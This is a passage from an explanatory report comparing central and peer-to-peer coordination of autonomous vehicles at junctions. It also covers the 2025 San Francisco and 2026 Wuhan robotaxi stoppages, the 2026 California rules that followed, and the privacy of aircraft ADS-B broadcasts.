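| 0.4 | 10.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.49 | 99.8 s | 5.1 s | 2.6 s |

Grouping makes some cars wait for others that arrived after them, yet it lowers the average delay. It also brings back something like the phases of a traffic light, but much shorter and with no amber.

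A central planner can make vehicles cross in groups without being programmed to do so. In *Early Versus Late Traffic Management For Autonomous Agents*, Ghori, Adil and Feron (2024) simulated a controller that repeatedly calculated the best movements for all vehicles within a given distance of a crossing. When vehicles on crossing paths had to keep further apart, they slowed down and crossed in groups, which Ghori and colleagues compare to reinventing the traffic light.

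The main question was how early the controller should take over. Widening its zone from a radius of 25 metres to 120 metres cut average delay by up to 12.5%. Extending it to 180 metres brought no further benefit but took more computing time. At the simulated speed of 15 metres per second, a vehicle covers 120 metres in eight seconds, so in this simple case there was no benefit in starting central control earlier than that before the crossing.

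### Where traffic lights do better

First come, first served is the most common rule in research on managed junctions, according to a survey by Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*. The rule seems fair and is easy to compute, but Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) showed in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* that it can cause more delay than traffic lights.

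The simplest example is a junction between a three-lane main road and a one-lane side road. In each six-second interval, six cars can cross from the main road, or two from the side road, or a mixture such as three and one. In each of two intervals, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the side road, which is more than the junction can handle. A traffic light would let all twelve main-road cars through first, so the four side-road cars would each wait 12 seconds, a total of 48. First come, first served alternates between the roads and delays twelve of the sixteen cars, by a total of 96 seconds. This rule gives every car equal weight, even though each side-road car holds up three main-road cars.

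Timed lights can also keep a group of cars moving through several junctions in a row. A reservation manager may break up the group, because it grants a slot to a car on a long, empty side road before the group is close enough to request one. In the example by Levin and colleagues, six main-road cars lose six seconds each to let two others through, whereas timed lights would have made only those two wait.

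In the most troubling example, a reservation manager makes congestion worse by changing which route cars choose. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour choose between a main road that takes 80 seconds and a side road that takes 60 seconds but can carry only 1,200 cars an hour. A light where the roads rejoin makes cars from the side road wait almost 30 seconds on average, so they all choose the main road and traffic flows. When a reservation manager removes this wait, every car chooses the side road, and the queue before the fork grows by 600 cars an hour for as long as the demand lasts. Cars keep choosing the side road because the queue is behind them by the time they reach the fork, and both roads ahead look clear.

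The manager at the far end cannot detect this problem because traffic at its own junction is moving freely. To prevent the queue, it would have to delay cars from the side road even when nobody else was waiting. Each manager has central control of its junction but only local control within the city, so it can miss problems that appear only at the larger scale.

Levin and colleagues then simulated three parts of the road network in Austin, Texas.

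| Area | Existing control | Minutes per car, existing control | Minutes per car, first-come reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main roads, Lamar and 38th Street, at full demand | Lights | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| I-35 motorway, at 70% of demand | Ordinary merging | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Downtown, 546 junctions, at full demand | Lights and merging | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Reservations halved travel time in the downtown grid, where most crossing roads are of similar size and drivers have other routes if one is slow. Reservations did worse where a large road met smaller ones. On the motorway, cars trying to join experienced most of the delay. The researchers are not certain why, but suggest that cars on a road with several lanes can send more requests at once than cars on a single-lane ramp.

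These results are evidence against only one of the rules a manager could use. Since a manager can imitate a traffic light, some reservation rule always does at least as well as the light. But finding a better rule may require the manager to know more. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes that managers delay or advance cars according to their chosen routes, to discourage choices that worsen congestion. Such a manager would need to know a car's route as well as its next turn. *LIDSA* (2026) also keeps a central arbiter, which considers the cars' intentions and priorities when assigning the right of way.

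### Claims without a manager

A manager requires equipment at every junction, which is hard to justify where traffic is light. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system for these junctions in which cars communicate only with each other.

Each car broadcasts a claim again and again. It contains the car's identification number, its lane and turn, the times at which it will enter and leave the junction, and whether it is already standing at the line. A counter shows which of its messages is the newest. Two claims conflict if the paths cross and the times overlap. Every car applies the same rules to decide who goes first:

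- A car standing at the line has priority over any car still moving.
- Between two moving cars, the one that will leave the junction sooner has priority.
- Between two standing cars, priority goes to the one on the right.
- If neither is on the right, a car going straight ahead has priority over one that is turning.
- If the cars are still equal, the lower identification number wins.

A car that loses must claim a later slot. In the earlier example, B would have to do this because A would leave the junction before it, while C could cross at once. The result is the same as with the manager. A car must broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds before it enters, so that other cars have time to contest it.

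Cars may broadcast only within 75 metres of the junction, although their radios reach about 200 metres. The limit ensures that a car hears the existing claims before it makes its own. On a straight road, a car 125 metres before the junction can hear one 75 metres beyond it. The approaching car then has another 50 metres to collect claims before it may broadcast.

Most lies would be dangerous for the liar, because a car that gives a false lane or exit time risks a collision. But a moving car can gain by claiming to be stopped at the line, because this gives it priority over all cars that honestly report they are moving. The protocol does nothing to discourage this. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest spot checks at random junctions, much as police enforce traffic law today. Each message carries a digital signature tied to the car's identification number, which would help inspectors but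 also reveals to everyone nearby which car is passing.

The simulated junction had one lane in each direction. Its traffic light gave each direction ten seconds of green in turn, the best of ten patterns the researchers tried.

| Cars per second, all directions | Claims among cars | Four-way stop | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Almost no delay | About 3 s | About 18 s |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | Some delay, but cars rarely stop | Queues form | Almost unchanged |
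| 0.35 to 0.4 | Works much like a four-way stop | Deadlock | Slightly more delay |
| Above 0.4 | Traffic backs up | Deadlock | Still copes |

Having cars exchange claims with each other was therefore the best of these methods up to about 0.35 cars per second, or 1,260 an hour. The researchers recommend a managed junction above 0.4 cars per second, or 1,440 an hour. The managed single-lane junction in the earlier simulation handled one car per second with hardly any delay, although none of its cars turned.

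The low limit results largely from the rule that favours standing cars. It applies even when the paths do not cross, so a single waiting car cancels the claims of all the moving ones. In busy traffic at least one car is nearly always waiting, and every car then has to stop before it can claim a slot. A different rule might have let the same peer-to-peer design carry more traffic.

Losing messages is more dangerous without a manager. A car that receives no messages stays out of a managed junction because it has no permission to enter, but in the peer-to-peer system it enters because it has received no objection. In simulations of the peer-to-peer system at 0.3 cars per second, nothing went wrong while fewer than 40% of messages were lost. With losses of 40% to 60%, five of 1,200 half-hour runs ended in a collision, and with losses of 70%, seven of 200 did. Repeated broadcasts therefore let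 the system tolerate many lost messages, but it has no safe default if the radio fails completely.

The same car could use both systems. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest that a car approaching an unfamiliar junction should try to contact a manager and use claims if it gets no answer. They meant this as a way to tell managed junctions from unmanaged ones, but it could also serve as a fallback when a manager fails. The fallback would be risky if only some cars lost contact, because cars with a confirmed slot would not be broadcasting claims or giving way to those of other cars.

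### Sensors without messages

Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani (2025) also removed the messages in *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections*. Each car uses its own sensors to measure the other cars' positions and speeds. Every lane leads in only one direction, so a car's lane shows where it is going. Each car can then work out which of the junction's 16 conflict zones (the places where two paths cross) every other car will need.

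A car's priority is its speed divided by its distance from the junction. A car 40 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second is four seconds from the junction, so it has priority over a car 30 metres away travelling at 5 metres per second, which is six seconds away. A car accelerates if it has the highest priority for every zone on its path, or if it will reach each zone at least a second after the cars with higher priority have left. Otherwise it brakes. It repeats the calculation at every time step.

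Cars cannot block each other in a circle, because one of them always has the highest priority and can proceed. If two cars have exactly equal priority, each decides at random whether to treat itself as first. The chance that they are still tied after ten steps is about one in a thousand. A car that has waited too long also moves up in priority.

When the approaches become crowded, cars further back wait while a queue on a crossing road clears, so the cars form groups like those in Tachet and colleagues' work, but without a manager.

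In simulations of this junction with a peak of 3,600 cars an hour, cars with no coordinator or radio had an average delay of 0.9 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds under a rule based purely on order of arrival. Their maximum throughput was 6,840 cars an hour, against 6,680 for a traffic light that adjusted to the queues.

Inaccurate sensors increased delays but caused no collisions. The researchers added typical errors of one metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. Average delay rose from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds in the lightest of three traffic levels and from 4.1 to 8.1 seconds in the middle one. In the heaviest, where demand exceeded capacity, it rose from 181 to 194 seconds. The tests did not include cars hidden behind a building or a lorry, which a radio message can warn of but a camera cannot.

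Soltani and colleagues compared their method with a simple first-come, first-served rule, not with Dresner and Stone's manager and its grid of tiles. The large difference in delay shows that arrival order is a poor way to rank cars, but not that sensors can outperform a well-designed manager. The method also relies on every car following the same algorithm, so an error in that algorithm could affect all of them at once.

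### Recent comparisons and physical tests

Work from 2026 supports both using a manager and doing without one. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (2026) describes a method in which each car decides whether to go or yield without a coordinator, by weighing its conflicts with other cars and their order of arrival. In two scenarios, the last car left the junction at about the same time as it did under first come, first served. In the third, it left earlier.

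*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) reports the opposite result. Central control from the roadside did better on efficiency, safety and comfort than two methods in which each car made its own decisions, one of them based on the self-driving software Autoware. This held even with a delay of 50 milliseconds for sending messages and making decisions. The tests used digital models of three Japanese junctions, including a ramp that joins a fast road and a T-junction without lights.

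These findings are compatible because each research group tested its design against a fairly simple alternative. Peers can beat a manager that serves cars in order of arrival, and a manager can beat cars that apply local rules. The evidence lacks a test of a manager that groups cars sensibly against peers that do the same, at equal safety and on the same roads.

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, which can overstate how well central planners in particular perform. A simulation can pause while the manager calculates a plan, whereas real cars would keep moving. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues found no study that set a time limit for this calculation.

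Physical tests remain small. The Japanese project included a real-world proof of concept. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) describes one-tenth-scale model cars crossing their own path on a figure-of-eight track under a central controller. The test was meant to show that self-driving, radio and scheduling work together, so it did not compare the controller with a peer-to-peer system. Full-size robotaxis share junctions with human drivers and ordinary traffic lights, which can go dark in a power cut.

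## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes. No manager controlled the junctions, and the cars could drive themselves. But when a car's software was uncertain about a dark signal, it sent a confirmation request to remote staff and waited for the answer. That evening, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

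### From the fire to the suspension

The outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to the electricity company PG&E. It peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of them were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The timeline below comes mostly from that filing and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

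| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's large outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks; Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
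| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, or almost two per car. The county transportation authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026) counts stops, and Waymo did not have that many cars in the city. More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to retrieve the car. The total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in traffic jams, so it overstates the problem in that respect. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

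SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. In seven of the incidents, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the harm caused by the stalled cars from the harm the blackout would have caused anyway.

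Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and then, too, Waymo acted only after the mayor contacted the company.

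### How a short check became a long wait

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, a car sends its remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send advice but do not steer the car.

The answer is formally advice, but the car waits for it, so in practice it works as permission. A car without an answer stands still, like a train without a movement authority, but at the junction, in front of other traffic.

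Experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff, because the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo later reported that the cars' requests had piled up at the remote centre, so lost contact was probably not the main cause. Weak reception may still have prolonged some stops.

A simple queue shows how the delay builds up. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose 40 staff each need 30 seconds for a check, so that together they clear 80 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After *t* minutes, 20*t* requests are waiting, and a new one must wait

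20*t* / 80 = *t* / 4 minutes.

After eight minutes the wait is two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 7.5 minutes to reach the front. If the rate then falls to 60 a minute, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear, so delays continue after the surge has ended.

The example assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate. In a real fleet they would slow down, because a waiting car sends no new ones. If a fleet sends 100 requests a minute when every car is moving, and the staff can clear 80, the queue stops growing once a fifth of the cars are waiting, because the rest send only 80 a minute. A fifth of the fleet is then always standing at junctions.

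### Doubts that arrive together

This staffing can look generous on an ordinary day. Suppose the same 40 staff normally receive 50 requests a minute, and each car's requests are independent of the others'. The number of requests per minute would have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. More than 80 requests would arrive in about one minute in 30,000, or once every three weeks, and the staff would clear the excess almost immediately.

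A blackout raises the average rate of requests. Cars all over the affected area meet dark signals in the same hours, and because they run the same software, the same situations tend to trigger requests from all of them. The effect resembles a common-cause failure, although no car had broken down. Each request was a reasonable precaution, but the cars could not detect how many others were sending requests.

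A larger fleet is more vulnerable to a surge like this. With four times as many cars, the average is 200 requests a minute and the standard deviation is about 14. A capacity of 260 requests a minute gives the same protection against random variation, so the company needs only 30% spare capacity, compared with 60% for the smaller fleet. But if a blackout doubles the number of requests, the smaller fleet's queue grows by 20 requests a minute and the larger fleet's by 140.

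Waymo acknowledges part of this. It set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when they worked during smaller outages, and says it is now adapting them to its current scale. At a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026, the company said it had about 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The supervisors were particularly troubled that some of these staff work in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, answered that their location had made no difference in the blackout. The queue supports this, since its length depends on how many people answer and how fast. In the example, ten more staff would have prevented the backlog, but only if they had been at work when the surge began.

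### Letting the cars decide

One lesson is that the cars sent staff too many requests. After the blackout, Waymo updated its whole fleet to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively". Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests from cars inside it. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

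The update moves authority from the remote staff to the cars, but it depends on a central view of the fleet. A car that detects one dark signal cannot tell a faulty light from a blackout, but the centre can, and one message from it prevents hundreds of identical queries from the cars. The monitor in the later Vienna experiment divided the work with the drones in a similar way.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars can handle most dark signals, but weaker evidence about the junctions where cars requested help, which were presumably harder. A car that waits there unnecessarily adds to the congestion, and one that goes when it should wait may hit somebody. Because every car receives the same update, any mistake in it would affect them all.

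Waymo's cars could also have waited somewhere better than a traffic lane. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a human, while a level 3 car may rely on one to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. On this view, Waymo's cars needed a better fallback mode as much as they needed faster replies. For instance, a car that has waited a minute for a reply could look for a place to pull over.

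### Managing the fleet as a whole

The opposite lesson is that the cars needed more central direction. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose three of them are stopped in one lane and the rear car asked for help first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they first check a car that cannot move. By the time the road ahead is clear, the junction may look different and the car may have to ask again. To clear such a jam, somebody has to work out which car to free first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

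Dresner and Stone's junction manager avoided a similar problem by giving the front car in a queue its slot first. Smith suggests that companies in this industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, and that delays can then grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. This is speculation about Waymo, but the company told the supervisors in March that it was introducing a form of triage, according to SFCTA.

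The decision to withdraw the fleet is a stronger argument for central direction, because no single car could have made it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The outage peaked at about 3 p.m., and Waymo kept offering rides for almost three more hours. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company suspended service around the time that PG&E's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic, and it had not cancelled trips earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Those reasons are understandable, but the delay meant that the cars were still on the streets when the requests began to pile up.

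Another jam, on 4 July 2026, also points towards central direction. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some stood until their batteries were empty and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked the road for hours. More freedom to cross junctions would not have helped a car that was boxed in. A dispatcher who knew the date of the fireworks and the charge of every battery could have sent fewer cars.

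The two lessons conflict only over who should decide what a car does when it is unsure at a junction. The case for letting the car decide is stronger, because it can act in seconds and there cannot be enough remote staff for every emergency. Withdrawing the fleet and clearing jams require a view of many cars, so the central coordinator should handle them. This division works only while the cars can receive messages. An earthquake might knock out the networks for hours, and the cars would then have to get out of the way without instructions.

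### The Wuhan stoppage

Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from another fleet, Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The cars stopped in traffic instead of pulling over. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some passengers were afraid to get out. One man sat in a car on the Third Ring Road for almost two hours. A video he gave to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* showed his calls to the help number on the car's screen being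 cut off repeatedly. The police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the stationary taxis.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A power cut outside the company's control | A suspected failure in the company's own system |
| Onset | Gradual, over several hours | Sudden |
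| Cars affected | Some of the 829 in the area, many of them more than once | At least 100 |
| How stops ended | The car drove on in over 96% of cases | Some passengers waited up to two hours |
| Where the cars stood | At junctions and in traffic lanes | In traffic lanes, some on ring roads |
| Help by telephone | Long waits for dispatchers | Calls cut off, according to one passenger |

"System failure" could mean a fault in a central server that every car depended on, or a fault in software that every car carried. If a server failed, cars with more authority to act on their own could have kept driving or at least left the road. If the cars' software failed, more authority would not have helped, and only a separate, simpler program for pulling over might have. A larger remote staff would not have prevented the stoppage in either case, but it would have shortened the waits in San Francisco.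 Both fleets had a poor degraded mode, since a car in difficulty could end up standing in traffic.

Chinese authorities responded more sharply than Californian ones. They called for a review, suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026).

### Proof of readiness and the rules of 2026

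Koopman called the San Francisco blackout "a shot across the bow" and argued that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that robotaxi companies could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

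San Francisco asked the CPUC for something similar in February 2026. It wanted every company to write an emergency plan scaled to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, and test it in joint exercises. The city's main fear is that stalled cars might block fire engines or evacuation routes after an earthquake, when broken gas pipes can start fires. The calculation for the larger fleet supports scaling the plans to fleet size. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and it had already made improvements. This reply addresses dark traffic lights, but an earthquake would bring other problems, such as blocked roads and network outages.

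Regulators had trouble getting the facts. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the figure, 1,593, three weeks later. The city still had no data on the length or location of each stop, which it would need to check Waymo's account.

The most substantial new rules came on 28 April from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these among them:

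- Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.
- Remote staff must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report cars that become immobilised.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which it operates.

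The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They were only partly a response to the blackout, because a 2024 state law already required the hotline and the closed areas. The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The closed areas create a new kind of central command, in which a city official gives the company an order and the company passes it to its cars. On 20 December the city had asked companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocked the street anyway. However, a car that is stuck or out of contact cannot follow an order to leave. The department also announced no limit on how long a car may wait for its company's remote staff, the delay that started the trouble.

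The CPUC did less. In May it asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that Waymo cars might block its buses and trams, citing the blackout as an example. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the protest aside because the cars' road safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles and broader policy belongs in the CPUC's rulemaking. But the first draft decision from that rulemaking, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dealt with exemptions, permits and airports, and left out the emergency plans that San Francisco had asked the CPUC to take up early.

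In November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), and was not a response to the blackout.

Waymo also changed when it takes its cars off the road. It suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company and Mayor Lurie then announced a pause before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Like NATS when it held aircraft on the ground in 2023, Waymo gave up throughput so that fewer vehicles would need help at once. This works for storms because forecasters can predict them,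 but an earthquake would happen while the cars were already on the road.

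## Privacy: who learns where each vehicle is

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had records of its cars' stops that the city lacked. Central control can still protect privacy better than local autonomy, although people often assume the opposite because a coordinator gathers such knowledge in one place. Vehicles without a coordinator often have to broadcast their locations to anyone who listens. A coordinator can receive the same information over a private link and delete it afterwards, although nothing forces it to. Which arrangement is more private therefore depends on who receives each vehicle's state, who keeps it and for how long.

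### Aircraft that announce themselves

With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft finds its position by satellite and broadcasts it twice a second. It also sends its altitude, speed, call sign and a 24-bit address that normally stays the same until the aircraft is sold. Controllers receive these messages, and other aircraft can receive them too. The United States has required ADS-B transmitters in most busy airspace since January 2020.

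The safety case for broadcasting is strong. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people, and US accident investigators believe that wider use of ADS-B could have prevented it. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that negotiators from both houses of Congress agreed in December 2026 on a bill that would require all aircraft that must broadcast, including military ones, to also carry receivers by the end of 2031.

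The messages are not encrypted, and a cheap receiver can pick them up from up to 600 kilometres away. Volunteers around the world send them to websites that show aircraft live and store their past flights. Encryption would not easily solve this privacy problem. If only controllers could read the messages, other aircraft could not use them to keep clear, and if every aircraft in the world had the key, somebody would probably leak it.

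Stored flight records can reveal meetings as well as positions. *The Real First Class?* (Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues, 2018) analysed the movements of 542 aircraft used by 113 governments. By looking for government aircraft that were in the same place at the same time, the study found 47 public meetings and 18 that were not public. Such tracking can also serve the public. Strohmeier's slide deck *Elon, Twitter X, and the PIA* (2023) describes how Geneva prosecutors relied partly on flight data when they opened a money-laundering investigation into the vice president of Equatorial Guinea.

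Others use the broadcasts to collect money. More than 100 US airports have signed up to a service that identifies aircraft partly from ADS-B and bills their operators for landing fees, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Los Angeles County uses the data to find aircraft subject to property tax, as Walsh (2026) reports in *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes*. Pilots' groups accept that airports may charge fees but object to their using a safety tool to collect them. The objection matters for safety because business and private operators told the FAA that the lack of privacy was a barrier to fitting ADS-B, and an aircraft that does not broadcast is harder for everybody else to avoid.

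Florida, Montana and Louisiana have restricted this kind of billing. According to Ryan (2026), in *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*, the U.S. House's aviation safety bill would forbid it without the owner's consent, and a consumer group opposes that clause. As of October 2026, the Senate's bill had no such clause. Even where airports are banned from sending these bills, anyone with a receiver can still record the flights.

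### Temporary addresses and how trackers see through them

US authorities have tried since 2000 to give aircraft operators some privacy. Their older method, now called Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed, lets an owner ask for an aircraft to be left off public displays. It binds only websites that use the FAA's data feed. Websites that rely on volunteers' receivers can ignore it, and anyone who compares the two can identify the aircraft whose owners asked to hide them.

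The newer method changes what the aircraft broadcasts. Under the Privacy ICAO Address programme, which began in 2020, an operator receives a temporary address that the public registry does not link to the aircraft. The operator must also use a call sign from an outside company. According to the FAA's page *ADS-B Privacy*, an operator may get a new address every 20 days. The aircraft may use the temporary address only in airspace that the United States manages, so even a flight from Minneapolis to Boston must use the permanent one if it crosses Canada.

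In *Flying in Private Mode*, Michel and Strohmeier (2021) tested the programme with five months of volunteers' data from 2020. They found 16 aircraft with temporary addresses and identified them all, although their abstract gives the number as 14. Some operators had kept the same call sign when they changed address, which made their aircraft immediately identifiable. For the others, the researchers searched for an aircraft that had landed at the airport where the new address first appeared and had apparently never left. They then compared the flight patterns before and after the change.

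However, an aircraft can hide only among others that change their addresses at the same airport during the same period, so one that changes alone gains no privacy. If *k* similar aircraft change together, a tracker who guesses is right with probability 1/*k*. With two aircraft at each change, the chance of following one of them through three changes is (1/2)³, or one in eight.

Because so few aircraft had joined, Michel and Strohmeier simulated larger fleets that flew between 100 airports and changed addresses every 28 days.

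| Aircraft in the programme | Share that a tracker could still follow after 150 days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 87.9% |
| 100 | 57.8% |
| 200 | 15.3% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

These figures overstate how well the programme protects privacy, because the simulated aircraft flew at random and were all of one type. Real aircraft often fly back to where they came from, and their speed and climb help reveal their type. With 200 aircraft, a tracker who could tell seven types apart was still following 50.3% of them after 200 days, compared with 7.7% for a tracker who could not. An aircraft that the tracker has lost also reveals its identity again the next time it flies abroad.

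Better-timed address changes would make aircraft harder to track. In a fleet of 100, the tracker could still follow 69.2% of the aircraft after 100 days. If all of them changed address on the same date, the share fell to 44.0%. If each changed before every flight, it was below 1% after 42 days. Changing before every flight would give the best privacy that address changes can provide, but under the present rules the operator has to reprogram the transmitter and have its broadcasts checked each time.

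The industry's verdict is mixed. In Aviation Week's podcast *How FAA Is Reshaping The Privacy Landscape For Aircraft Owners*, Doug Carr of the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) acknowledged that enthusiasts had matched new addresses to aircraft very quickly. The FAA responded by shortening the interval between changes and replacing compromised addresses faster. A year later, in NBAA's *Ensuring Effective FAA Data Protections* (2026), Carr said the programmes "absolutely work for operators who take their tracking seriously". Both statements can be true if an operator keeps changing addresses faster than hobbyists can match them. However, Carr represents the operators and gave no measurements. The study's data are also limited to the programme's first months, when the minimum interval was 60 days.

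The government can still identify an aircraft that uses a temporary address. The FAA keeps the link to the real registration and can give it to the defence and homeland security departments or to local police, but withholds it from people who file freedom-of-information requests. In this case the aircraft's privacy comes from a central body, because the peer-to-peer broadcast offers none.

Congress has also tried to stop people from linking aircraft to their owners' names. A 2024 law gave the FAA until May 2026 to set up a procedure for withholding private owners' personal details on request. The agency opened an online form in March 2025, and owners had used it for about 170 aircraft within weeks, according to Aviation Week. The pilots' association AOPA and three other groups asked the FAA in a July 2026 letter, *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024*, to release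 owners' details only for the registry's original purposes. *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still considering whether to hide more of these details without waiting for a request.

There are reasons to keep some access to the registry. Manufacturers use it to send owners safety notices, and buyers and lenders use it to check who owns an aircraft, in a market that NBAA puts at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. Hiding the names now also wouldn't remove them from copies people have already downloaded.

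### Pseudonyms for cars

The junction protocol in which cars send each other claims has the same weakness over a shorter range, because every signed claim includes the car's permanent identification number. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues present the permanent number as protection against saboteurs, who cannot hide their identity while using the protocol. But the protocol needs the number only to tell cars apart and break ties, and a temporary number would do both.

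Under standards for connected cars, a car signs its messages with a digital key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the key belongs to a genuine car. If the car always used the same certificate, anyone who collected its messages could reconstruct its journeys. The car therefore holds a set of short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that do not name it. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports that most European proposals give a car between 10 and 100 pseudonyms for a week.

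The authority that issued all of a car's pseudonyms could link them, so the American scheme, the Security Credential Management System, divides the work between separate bodies:

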